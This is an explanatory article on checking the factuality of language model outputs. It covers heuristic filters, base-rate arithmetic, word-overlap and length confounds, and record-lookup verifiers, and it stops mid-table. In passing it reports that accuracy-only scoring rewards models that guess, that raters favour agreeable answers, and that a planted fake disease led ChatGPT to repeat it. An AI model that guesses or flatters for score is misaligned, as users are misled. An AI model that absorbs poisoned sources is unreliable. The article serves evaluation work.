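# Heuristic filters and model-based verification for checking the factuality of language model outputs

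## What a factuality check decides and how it is scored

A large language model writes text by predicting the next word or word fragment, one at a time, from patterns in the text it was trained on. The result is usually fluent but sometimes false, and readers often cannot tell from the wording whether it is true. A factuality check is software that examines a model's answer, before or after it reaches the reader, and either accepts it or flags it as suspect. Many checks examine one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the year, because either could be wrong while the other is right.

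Heuristic filters, the checks that need the least compute, apply a fixed rule or a simple statistic, such as matching a pattern or looking up a name in a list, without using a model to judge what the text means. A verifier is a model that judges whether a claim is true or whether some text supports it. Verifiers usually need more compute and take longer. Filters and verifiers also tend to check different things, so comparing only their accuracy figures can be misleading.

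### Why fluent models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that two stages of a model's development contribute to hallucination. In pretraining, the model fits the statistics of its training text. It learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur throughout the text. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so if the training text contains it once or never, the model has little information from which to predict it. But a date normally follows "was born on", so the model is likely to produce one anyway.

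Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model generates errors. If the model's own probabilities are used to sort valid statements from random errors, in an even mix of the two, the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes. The bound also has two correction terms, which drop out when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals, which appear many times, wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times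 for Kalai's birthday "if you know".

Later training reduces such errors, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which gives no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. It did so by answering nearly everything, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors. Human approval may add to the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that raters whose judgements steer training prefer responses that agree with them.

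*PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it. A second model used to check the output will often have the same gaps in knowledge if its training was similar.

### Factual and supported

A claim is factual if it is true of the world. It is supported if it follows from a given text, which may be wrong. Researchers use "hallucination" for both false claims and unsupported ones, which causes a lot of confusion.

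A claim can have published support and still be false, as happened with bixonimania. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented this condition, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes too much. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that they uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not yet been reviewed. ChatGPT could then suggest bixonimania to users who described itchy eyes and pink eyelids, Smithsonian Magazine reported. A check that compared "screen use causes bixonimania" with either study would have passed it. Searching for further evidence might have made the claim look better supported for a while, because three researchers cited the fake studies as genuine in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake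 Disease* lists their paper as since retracted.

The reverse case needs no hoax. Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, the reference answer is "Blue", and a model answers "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean". Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, use this example of a true addition that the reference does not support. They write the two criteria as separate rules, for an answer made of claims c and a reference R:

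- The answer fails on support if R does not entail at least one claim c.
- The answer fails on fact if R contradicts at least one claim c, or if at least one specific, checkable claim c is false.

To test how much it matters whether a judge checks for support or for factual correctness, researchers collected 900 answers to questions from three standard sets and had a person label each for factual correctness. They then gave the answers to several judge models, along with the reference answers. Of the 300 answers written by the small open model Llama-3-8B, 134 were labeled wrong and 166 correct. When instructed to flag anything the reference did not support, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of the correct answers and missed one wrong answer. When the instruction separated "absent from the reference" from "contradicted by the reference" and allowed true additions, the same model flagged 20 correct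 answers and missed 13 wrong ones. GPT-5.4 therefore flagged most of the 110 because it was following an instruction to check for support, not because it misjudged them.

Support scores can be almost the same whether the source is true or false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into sentences, and a judge model rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its input. Across 32,832 matched outputs, sentences written from deliberately false data scored 0.049 lower than those written from true data. The gap was 0.177 with a second judge, which the researchers trusted less.

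Testing whether the source supports each claim is probably right for a summary of a contract, since the reader wants to know what the contract provides. Some researchers record both support and correctness. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) judges each claim separately for its source and its correctness. An answer that gives the wrong number of restaurants when the supplied brief lists 79 counts as misreading the evidence, while one that invents a number of stations when the brief doesn't mention transit counts as going beyond it. Correct outside knowledge has its own category. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) makes a similar distinction in summaries between "Out-Dependent" sentences, which outside knowledge supports, and "Fabricated" ones, which nothing supports.

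### The kinds of check

Since a pass means only as much as the material behind it, it helps to sort checks by that material.

| Material the check uses | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The text alone (surface checks) | Does the wording have a form that tends to go with errors? |
| A fixed record (record lookups) | Does this name, number, quotation or identifier appear in a trusted list or database? |
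| A model's own knowledge | Does a model, with no evidence in front of it, judge the claim true? |
| A supplied text | Does the claim follow from this text? |
| Evidence found by search | Do the documents that the search returned bear the claim out? |

Every question in the table stands in for "is this true?", but the two can have different answers. The boundaries between kinds of check are also a little loose. For example, measuring word overlap between an answer and a source uses a second text, but it counts as a surface check because it compares only strings of letters.

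The literature often classifies checks differently from the table. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, group detection methods into five families by technique: retrieval, uncertainty, embedding, learning and self-consistency. This grouping is more useful for building a checker than for reading a result, because a trained classifier might see only the answer or also its source, and a pass means something different in each case. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, come closer to the table's division. They separate checks that compare a claim with outside evidence, regardless of who or what wrote the claim, from checks that use signals from the model that produced it, such as the probabilities it gave to its words or the agreement among several of its answers. Checks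 of the second kind belong in the third row, though they measure how confident or consistent the model is, and it can be both when its answer is false.

### Scoring a checker

The usual measures all come from four counts: false items flagged, false items missed, correct items flagged and correct items passed. If the check tests for support, "false" means "unsupported". Under the factual instruction, for example, GPT-5.4 flagged 121 of the 134 wrong answers, so its detection rate, which many papers call recall, was 90%. Its miss rate, which some papers call the false verification rate, was the remaining 10%. It also flagged 20 of the 166 correct answers, a false positive rate of 12%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 121 of 141, or 86%.

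Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on incorrect items (90%) and on correct items (88%), which gives 89%. Averaging helps because plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. If 2% of claims are false, a checker that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Many checkers produce a suspicion score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold above which to flag an item. AUROC avoids this choice, which is why Su and colleagues favour it. It is the chance that the checker gives a random false item a more suspicious score than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. But a deployed system still needs a threshold, and two checkers with the same AUROC can have quite different false positive rates at the thresholds their operators would want.

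A detection rate means very little on its own, because a useless checker could achieve a near-perfect one by flagging almost every item, correct or not. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested language models as checkers of financial statements. In nine of fourteen complete runs on one sample, the model wrongly flagged 95–100% of the correct items.

Errors in the labels also carry over into all these figures. A second person labelled 300 of Valjakka and colleagues' answers and agreed with the first on 271, or about 90%. A score of 89% against one person's labels may therefore be close to the highest that such labels can support. Many studies use no human labels. Valjakka and colleagues list several that count an answer as correct if it shares enough wording with a reference, and the cut-off differs between papers.

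### Why the base rate decides what a flag is worth

The detection rate and the false positive rate describe the checker. Precision depends on the traffic as well, through the base rate, the share of items that are false before any check. With d for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate:

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all items that are false and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are true and flagged.

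If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker with d = 0.90 and f = 0.10 flags 18 of the false claims and 98 of the 980 true ones. Only 18 of its 116 flags are right, about 15%, so a reviewer would mostly be confirming true statements. If 300 of the 1,000 claims are false, the same checker flags 270 false claims and 70 true ones, and about 79% of its flags are right. A base rate of 30% is plausible, since small open models in the sample of Valjakka and colleagues got about 30% of answers wrong on two of the three question sets.

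A pass, by contrast, becomes less reliable as the base rate of false claims rises. At the 2% base rate, 884 claims pass and 2 of them are false, about one in 440. At 30%, 660 pass and 30 are false, one in 22.

Rearranging the formula shows what a checker needs when errors are rare:

right flags per wrong flag = (d / f) × (b / (1 − b))

At a base rate of 2%, the last factor is 1/49, so the detection rate must be 49 times the false positive rate for half the flags to be right. If d is 0.90, f can be at most about 1.8%. Raising d from 0.90 to 1 helps little, but cutting f from 10% to 1% multiplies the number of right flags per wrong flag by ten. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) isolates the effect in a simulation unrelated to language models. Two nominally equally strict detectors searched for events in the same data, where 2% of the candidates were real. Their false positive rates were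 0.361 and 0.0027, and their precision was 0.053 and 0.882. *HALLMARK* (2026) finds the same problem in citation checking, where about 24 of every 25 flags from one model would be false alarms at a 2% base rate.

Error rates also depend on whether the item is a single claim or a whole answer, because even a low rate per claim adds up over a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, and that errors are independent (in practice they probably cluster). Then about 33% of answers contain at least one false claim. If a checker has a 10% false positive rate per claim, and its errors are also independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 88% of answers that are entirely true.

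### Cost and delay

Cost per check is the total spent on computing, model calls and search fees, divided by the number of items checked. Here too, the result depends on whether an item is a claim or a whole answer, since a verifier that makes one call per claim makes 20 calls for a 20-claim answer. The cost of catching a false claim also depends on the base rate. When 2% of claims are false, the checker in the example runs about 56 checks for each one it catches, and when 30% are false, it runs fewer than four. Neither cost includes the time people spend reviewing flags.

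Delay should be reported as both a median and a tail value. The median delay is the time within which half of the checks finish. The tail delay is the time that only the slowest few exceed, usually the slowest 5% or 1%. An average can hide these slow checks, and answers with many claims often include one. If 20 claims are checked at the same time and the answer waits for all of them, about 18% of answers will have to wait for a check in the slowest 1%, provided the delays are independent.

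The effect of a check's delay on the reader depends on whether it runs before or after the answer is shown. A blocking check holds back the answer until the check finishes. It can stop a false claim from reaching anyone, but the reader has to wait even when the check is unusually slow, and each false positive withholds or alters something true. If the check needs the complete answer, the reader also loses the word-by-word display that makes chatbots feel quick. A check that runs afterwards adds no wait. It can attach a correction, alert a person or measure how often the system errs, though the reader may already have acted on the answer. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute settles some items and passes the rest to one that uses more. This can lower the average compute and the median delay, but items that go through both checks use compute for both and wait for both.

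## Surface checks: patterns, length, word overlap and word frequency

Surface checks run on an ordinary processor, so an operator can apply them to every answer. In a few cases the form of a statement is enough to show that it is false, as when it gives someone's date of birth as 31 April. Far more often, form only correlates with error, and the measured strength of that correlation depends heavily on the test.

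### Refusals and hedges

A regular expression describes a set of strings. For example, `I (cannot|can't)` matches both "I cannot" and "I can't". A program searches the model's answer for strings that match the expression and reports any it finds.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek et al., 2026) used such a filter to find refusals among 720 model responses. The filter flagged any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that had fewer than 50 characters. In the first half of the data, it flagged 67 responses, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 63 were refusals, a precision of 94%. In the second half, it at first missed 20 refusals because they had a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the filter's pattern had a straight one. It caught them after the researchers converted the apostrophes. The researchers also checked the 154 refusals from both halves against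 a list of offensive words. Every refusal matched, because the program had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list.

Bugs like these are easy to fix once noticed. A more basic limit is that a match shows only that the model declined to answer, so it helps keep refusals out of an accuracy count but doesn't detect false claims. Rules written for one application also often work poorly in another. On factual questions, the 50-character rule would count "Paris" as a refusal. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) therefore describes phrase lists tailored to each application, and presents trained classifiers and model judges as more flexible alternatives.

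A filter for hedges looks for phrases such as "I think" and "might", on the assumption that models word their less reliable answers less firmly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Two people coded the hedges by hand, so the results are roughly what a very good phrase list could achieve. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers (the detection rate) and 11.1% of their right ones (the false positive rate), and the AUROC was 0.56, barely above guessing. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were also wrong 40% of the time. If only 2% of answers were false, the same detection and false positive rates would mean that only about one in 23 flagged answers was false.

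Hedging may be more informative in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that the word "alternatively" was more than four times as common in incorrect traces from Nemotron models as in correct ones. But a model can hedge in its reasoning and still give a definite answer. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) tested an abstention detector that combined keywords with a model judge. The detector labelled 43 of 100 responses as abstentions, while most human annotators labelled only 33. Most of its 13 false positives occurred because the judge gave too much weight to hedging, sometimes in responses that went on to give a definite answer.

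### Where form can settle the matter

A date check extracts each date with a regular expression and tests it against the calendar. It can flag "31 April" without further evidence, though there are rare historical exceptions to the usual calendar, such as Sweden's 30 February in 1712. In 2026, "the committee published its report in June 2031" is false, but "the licence expires in June 2031" may well be true. A rule that flags future dates is therefore safe only where the date must lie in the past, as in a date-of-birth field, or where the program can also recognise a past-tense verb.

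*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a similar arithmetic check for tables of clinical trial results. When a cell gives a count n and a percentage for a group of N patients, the program computes 100n/N and compares it with the printed percentage, using the table's rounding rules. If a table gives 37 of 120 patients as 38.0%, the program gets 30.8% and flags the cell. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, but the flag does not show which. A pass shows only that the numbers agree with each other, and a model could have invented all three so that they agree.

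The calculation is reliable, but something has to find the right numbers and choose the right calculation. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted numerical errors in recent preprints, such as swapped digits and percentages that sum to more than 100. Their reviewing system, SKEPTHICAL, uses models to pick out numerical statements and Python code to test them. It found 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found the same share with a one-sentence prompt and no code. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% with detailed instructions and 91% when it could also write and run its own checks, but that gap is uncertain because there were only about 45 planted errors.

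Statcheck, which predates language models, shows how such checks go wrong. It scans scientific papers for statistical tests and recomputes each p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) points out that researchers who run many tests should adjust their p-values. Statcheck is likely to flag the adjusted values as inconsistent but pass a paper that omits a necessary adjustment. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) adds that the program misses results in formats it doesn't expect, including most results in tables. A paper with no flags may therefore not have been checked at all, so an arithmetic filter should report how many items it tested as well as how many failed.

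Pass rates can also mislead when one set of entries has already been through the check. In *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), a program recomputed the efficiency of solar cells from their current, voltage and other reported values. The result was within 0.2 percentage points of the reported efficiency in 82.2% of 40,640 entries that people had compiled and in 99.6% of 4,279 entries that a model had extracted. The higher rate does not show that the model was more accurate, because the database applied the check to the model's entries as it took them in.

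A surface check can show only whether an identifier is correctly formed. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN is calculated from the other twelve, so a mismatch proves that the number is not a valid ISBN as written. An invented number still has a one in ten chance of passing. A DOI, the identifier that publishers give to papers, has a recognisable pattern but no universal check digit. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found that models occasionally produce DOIs that look right but are invalid. Detecting these requires looking up the DOI's record.

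A badly written pattern can also make a genuine identifier look fake. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers led nowhere. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), traces much of that figure to faulty text extraction from PDF files and to a DOI pattern that kept matching past the end of the identifier. After applying a stricter pattern to the papers' source files, followed by lookups and manual review, İlter found that 0.14% of the references were fabricated.

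### Word overlap with a source

A word overlap check computes the share of an answer's words that also occur in a source text. It flags answers with a low share, because an answer drawn from the source should reuse its vocabulary.

Suppose the source reads: "The warranty runs 24 months from delivery. Batteries are covered for 12 months." The table shows how much two answers overlap with it, measured by single words, by three-word sequences, and by ROUGE-L, a common measure. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and combines the two results into a score from 0 to 1.

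| Answer | Correct? | Words in the source | Three-word sequences in the source | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Batteries are covered for 24 months from delivery" | No | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 0.48 |
| "Battery cover lasts one year" | Yes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The false answer joins half of one sentence to half of the other, so every word in it comes from the source. The true answer is a paraphrase and shares no words with the source. Any threshold that flags the false answer therefore also flags the true one. Matching longer sequences is a stricter test, since "covered for 24" appears nowhere in the source, but the false answer still scores higher. Reducing words to their stems, so that "battery" matches "batteries" and "cover" matches "covered", raises the true answer's overlap to only two words in five. This check shows whether an answer uses the same words as the source.

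Across many answers, word overlap with the source gives some information about faithfulness. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, with one answer in each pair faithful to the filing and the other not. In the median faithful answer, 54.5% of the three-word sequences appeared in the filing, compared with 33.8% in the median unfaithful one.

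But the faithful answers fell into two groups, near-quotations with very high overlap and loose paraphrases with very little. A quarter of the faithful answers scored below 0.150, while a quarter of the unfaithful ones scored below 0.241. A filter that flagged every answer below 0.241 would catch a quarter of the unfaithful answers but wrongly flag more than a quarter of the faithful ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Raising the threshold to 0.453 would catch three quarters of the unfaithful answers but wrongly flag between a quarter and a half of the faithful ones. Chen and colleagues suggest combining overlap with another signal, such as a model's judgement of whether the source entails the answer.

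### Rare words

When a model adds a name that its source does not contain, the name is often rarer than the words around it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) built a check based on this difference in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*.

They start from a regularity in how often words occur. If one ranks the tokens (words or word fragments) of a large text so that the most frequent has rank 1, the frequency of the token at rank r is roughly:

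f(r) = C / (r + q)^s

C is a scaling constant. The exponent s sets how quickly frequency falls with rank, and q flattens the curve among the most frequent tokens. With q = 0 and s = 1, the formula becomes Zipf's law, under which the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin fitted the formula to text from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in five domains from news to code. It explained more than 94% of the variation in log frequency in 34 of 36 fits. They conclude that all six models can share one reference table of ranks, which they built from 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

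The rank deviation score compares a token's rank in that table with its rank in the passage under test:

Δ(w) = log₂( global rank of w / local rank of w )

For example, "phosphorylation" has a global rank of about 45,000. If it has rank 3 within a short paragraph, its score is log₂(45,000 / 3), or about 14 bits. A word such as "the" ranks near the top of both lists and scores near zero. When the generating model's own probabilities are available, a second version of the check also measures how much more likely each token was under the model than under the reference table. The scores can cover the whole answer or only its names, dates and numbers.

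A flag therefore means that rare words are unusually prominent in the answer. "Phosphorylation" scores the same 14 bits in a correct paragraph about biochemistry as in a wrong one. In the warranty example, "24 months" and "12 months" are both common phrases, so word frequency does little to distinguish them.

The results follow the same lines. They come from a pilot with a single scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three established tests:

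- FRANK contains news summaries in which people marked the errors. AUROC was 0.646 for names and other entities absent from the source article, 0.562 for entities swapped for others, and 0.585 overall. Errors such as a pronoun that points to the wrong person showed no significant separation from correct text.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. AUROC reached 0.940 on a category of errors about time, but was only 0.42 to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on categories such as science and politics.
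- On the summaries in HaluEval, a large set of generated hallucinations, most errors are paraphrases of the source that change its meaning, and the check performed at chance level.

Even the 0.646 depends on the set-up. When Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin compared several versions of the score using the same procedure, the best AUROC for absent entities was 0.559. The formula may also add little, since in a further test on 550 names from summaries, plain rarity in the Wikipedia table scored 0.622, higher than the two more elaborate scores. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin don't compare the method with a simple count of word frequencies, which they name as the first comparison to run next. Both are principals of a company, Evolutionairy AI, and a patent application on the method is in preparation.

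The check's clearest strength is its speed, which lets it run while the model is writing. It takes about 2.6 microseconds per token on an ordinary processor, or 0.139 milliseconds per passage if other software has already picked out the names. The paper estimates that this is up to 100,000 times faster than methods that sample several answers and compare them, which reach an AUROC of about 0.75. The estimate assumes that sampling takes 20 seconds, a figure taken from published configurations, not from a run on the same machine. If the check has to find the names itself, it takes 10.5 milliseconds per passage and is about 1,900 times faster than sampling.

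### Length, and tests that reward it

The simplest surface check counts the words and flags long answers. On HaluEval's question set, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin found that length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.965, which would be excellent for any checker.

The reason is how the test was made. *HaluEval* (2023) automatically generated 10,000 hallucinated answers to questions. The correct answers are mostly short names of about three tokens, while the hallucinated ones are fluent phrases of about 15. Any checker whose score rises with length will do well on such a test, whether or not it responds to truth. The financial answers that Chen and colleagues studied have the same flaw. A model wrote both the faithful and the unfaithful versions, and the unfaithful ones average 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for the faithful ones. The shortest unfaithful answer has 28 words, so a rule that flagged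 every answer of at least that length would catch all the unfaithful answers without consulting a filing, and would correctly pass more than half of the faithful ones.

A fairer test uses mistakes that models make when they are meant to answer correctly. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gave about 11,600 questions from three standard sets to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and asked for brief answers. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal, with refusals counting as hallucinations. The table shows average AUROC when the prompt included five example answers.

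| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across several answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (variation in the model's internal states across answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |

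Length rivals some of the complex detectors. On Mistral, the length of one answer matches Eigenscore and beats perplexity. It does not match semantic entropy on either model, and its performance falls to about 0.64 on both when the prompt has no example answers. The other two length scores need several answers to each question, so they lose most of the savings in computation. Some of the signal may come from refusals, which usually take a full sentence, while a correct answer takes a word or two. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 questions in one set, and a phrase list could probably have found most of those refusals.

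*The Illusion of Progress* also explains why length and several detectors had looked better in earlier work. That work often labelled answers by how much wording they shared with a reference, and a common rule counted a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 as wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813", so only one word overlaps and the answer counts as wrong, with a score of about 0.15. In another example, the reference for the number of episodes in a television season was "24 episodes", and a model's wrong answer of "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

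Three annotators judged 200 answers, chosen to include many cases where ROUGE and the model judge disagreed. They considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge marked. Neither figure applies to ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many hard cases. On the full data, when Mistral had no example answers to imitate, answer length had an average AUROC of 0.908 against ROUGE labels and 0.644 against the judge's labels. In another experiment, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers raised the measured AUROC on one question set from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no new information.

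Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that detectors get inflated AUROC when their scores and the correctness labels share a bias, such as one against long answers. Some detectors multiply together the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so a longer answer gets a lower product and looks more uncertain. ROUGE-L also gives long answers lower scores, even when they are true, so using it to label answers raises these detectors' AUROC. Labelling errors unrelated to a detector's score would only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any one method.

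In their own experiments, Santilli and colleagues found that length performed competitively when answers were labeled by word overlap but ranked last when model judges labeled them. This result is less favorable to length than the one in *The Illusion of Progress*. The difference may be due to how briefly the models answered, because length can only signal an error where correct answers are short.

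The main objection to using length as a filter is that when a question calls for an explanation, a long answer may be right and a short one may leave out what matters. *The Illusion of Progress* acknowledges that its heuristic may not handle long, accurate answers. Length also doesn't help when all the answers are about equally short. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 overall but only 0.449 on narrow questions with short answers. Length also varies for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested wrote answers to medical questions that were about 45% longer when the user mentioned being a patient, a physician or a researcher than when the user was anonymous. A fixed length limit would therefore flag answers to users who mention such a role more often.

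## Record lookups: matching names, numbers, quotations and identifiers

A record lookup extracts an item from a model's answer, such as a quotation, a dollar amount or the name of a software package. It normalises the item and the entries in a trusted record, putting them into one standard form so that "2,400" and "2400.00" count as the same number. It then tests whether the record contains the item, which gives a definite yes or no.

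A match proves that the item exists in the record, but not that the answer uses it correctly. In the warranty example, a lookup would find both "12 months" and "24 months" in the source, even though the false answer gave the wrong period for the batteries.

| Item | Record | What a match proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Source text | These words occur in the source | Whether they support the claim beside them |
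| Number | Database or company filing | This value occurs in the data | Whether it belongs to the right entity, year and unit |
| Package name | Public registry | Someone registered a package under this name | Whether it is safe, and whether the code needs it |
| Result that an agent reports | Log of tool calls | A tool returned this value | Whether the call was the right one and the data were correct |

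A failed match does not prove that the model invented the item, because the program may have extracted it badly or the record may be incomplete.

### Quotations

The strictest test compares a quotation with the source character by character, but it produces false flags when the stored source is messy. *ResearchQA* (2026) checks quotations from scientific papers against text extracted from PDF files. Extraction leaves hyphens at line breaks and spaces inside words, so faithful quotations regularly fail an exact match. The matcher therefore cleans both texts and, as a last resort, removes all spaces before comparing them. *ResearchQA* rejects comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, because an invented quotation on the right topic would have an embedding close to that of a real passage and would pass.

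Some fields also have conventions for altering quotations. The instructions in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of legal citation checking, cover two of them. In "[W]here Congress", the brackets mark a changed letter, so the search must leave that word out. An ellipsis marks omitted words, so the search must look for the fragments on either side separately. These allowances can let errors through. A matcher that only checks whether the fragments appear in the right order will accept "aspirin is … recommended for this group" as a quotation from a guideline that contains "aspirin is not recommended for this group".

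An accurate quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from four practice guidelines and attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. A program accepted exact matches, matches after normalising case and symbols, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% of quotations matched exactly and another 23.9% matched after normalisation.

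Claude Opus 5 supplied a matching quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks' gestation. The passage it quoted recommends the aspirin but doesn't mention the week.

Most of the shortfall came from quoting too little. When the judge searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of the model's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The judge seems reasonably reliable, since two of the researchers labelled 70 cases each and agreed with it about as often as with each other.

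### Numbers tied to a data source

A database may contain thousands of numbers, so finding a model's number somewhere in it is weak evidence that the number is correct. A stricter check requires the model to identify the entry each number comes from. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a protocol for this, developed at the World Bank. Each database entry has an identifier and stores an indicator, an entity such as a country, a date, a value and a unit. The model wraps each number in a tag that carries the identifier. The software that displays the answer then looks up the entry, compares the number with the stored value, and adds a verification mark if they agree. Untagged numbers appear without a mark. Only the display software adds marks, so the model can't fake one by writing a tick.

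The operator decides what counts as agreement. The rule can require exact equality, or it can allow rounding, approved abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, or a margin of error when the text includes a word such as "about". In one demonstration, the database gave Philippine GDP growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the exact rule flagged it. The rounding rule is more forgiving. It accepts a displayed value v against a stored value v\* if both round to the same number at d decimal places:

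round_d(v) = round_d(v\*)

With d = 0, the rule accepts "6" for a stored value of 5.7, as Solatorio intends. But it would also accept "6.4", which rounds to 6. Rounding only the stored value, to the precision the model displayed, would avoid this.

Solatorio proves that a marked number always agrees with its entry under the chosen rule, but gives no figures for how reliably models attach tags. The comparison also ignores the surrounding sentence. If a model gave the Philippine figure as Indonesia's growth and kept the Philippine tag, the number would still get a mark.

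*VeriFin* (2026), by Hall, Shome and Eiers, also checks what a number refers to. US companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels that give each figure's concept, period and unit. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures and formula the answer needs. Fixed rules then tie each figure to a filed value with the right labels, and accept the formula only if it comes from the question, the filing or a registry of standard definitions. A program computes the result and compares it with the answer, allowing for rounding. VeriFin abstains if it can't establish a figure or the formula.

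Across six answering models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong. On 600 questions about filings, a model judge accepted 166 correct answers from Qwen3-30B and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct and no wrong ones. This test favoured VeriFin because the researchers built the questions from the same calculation relationships in the filings that VeriFin uses as formulas. On 403 questions from an existing set, VeriFin accepted 282 correct answers from GPT-5.5, rejected 28 correct ones and abstained on 80 questions. Some of its false rejections came from choosing the wrong record, such as checking a correct answer for fiscal year 2025 against figures for 2026.

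### VERITYGATE

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, combines lookups of identifiers, names and numbers in one checker. In the test application, an optimisation program chooses one to three credit cards to suit a person's spending, and a language model, the narrator, explains the choice. The narrator writes a list of claims. For each one it also declares the claim's type and the evidence, names and numbers that the claim relies on. The checker compares these declarations with the optimiser's output at four gates:

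1. Every evidence identifier that the claim cites must exist in the output.
2. Every declared name, such as a card or spending category, must be on a list of allowed names.
3. Every declared number must exactly match a string on a list of allowed numbers. The integers 0 to 3 always pass.
4. The claim must cite the kind of evidence that its type requires. For example, a claim that justifies a card's annual fee must cite a break-even calculation.

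The program removes any claim that fails a gate, so the reader sees only those that pass all four.

Gupta tested 150 problems, made from 50 spending profiles with three goals each. Three narrators explained each problem twice, once with the full evidence and once with only a summary, which made 900 test cases. Gupta ran all 900 without repair and then with one repair pass, in which the narrator received the error messages and rewrote its claims. The table shows the results for narrators that had the full evidence.

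| Narrator | Claims rejected before repair | Claims rejected after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before | Passing claims per explanation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
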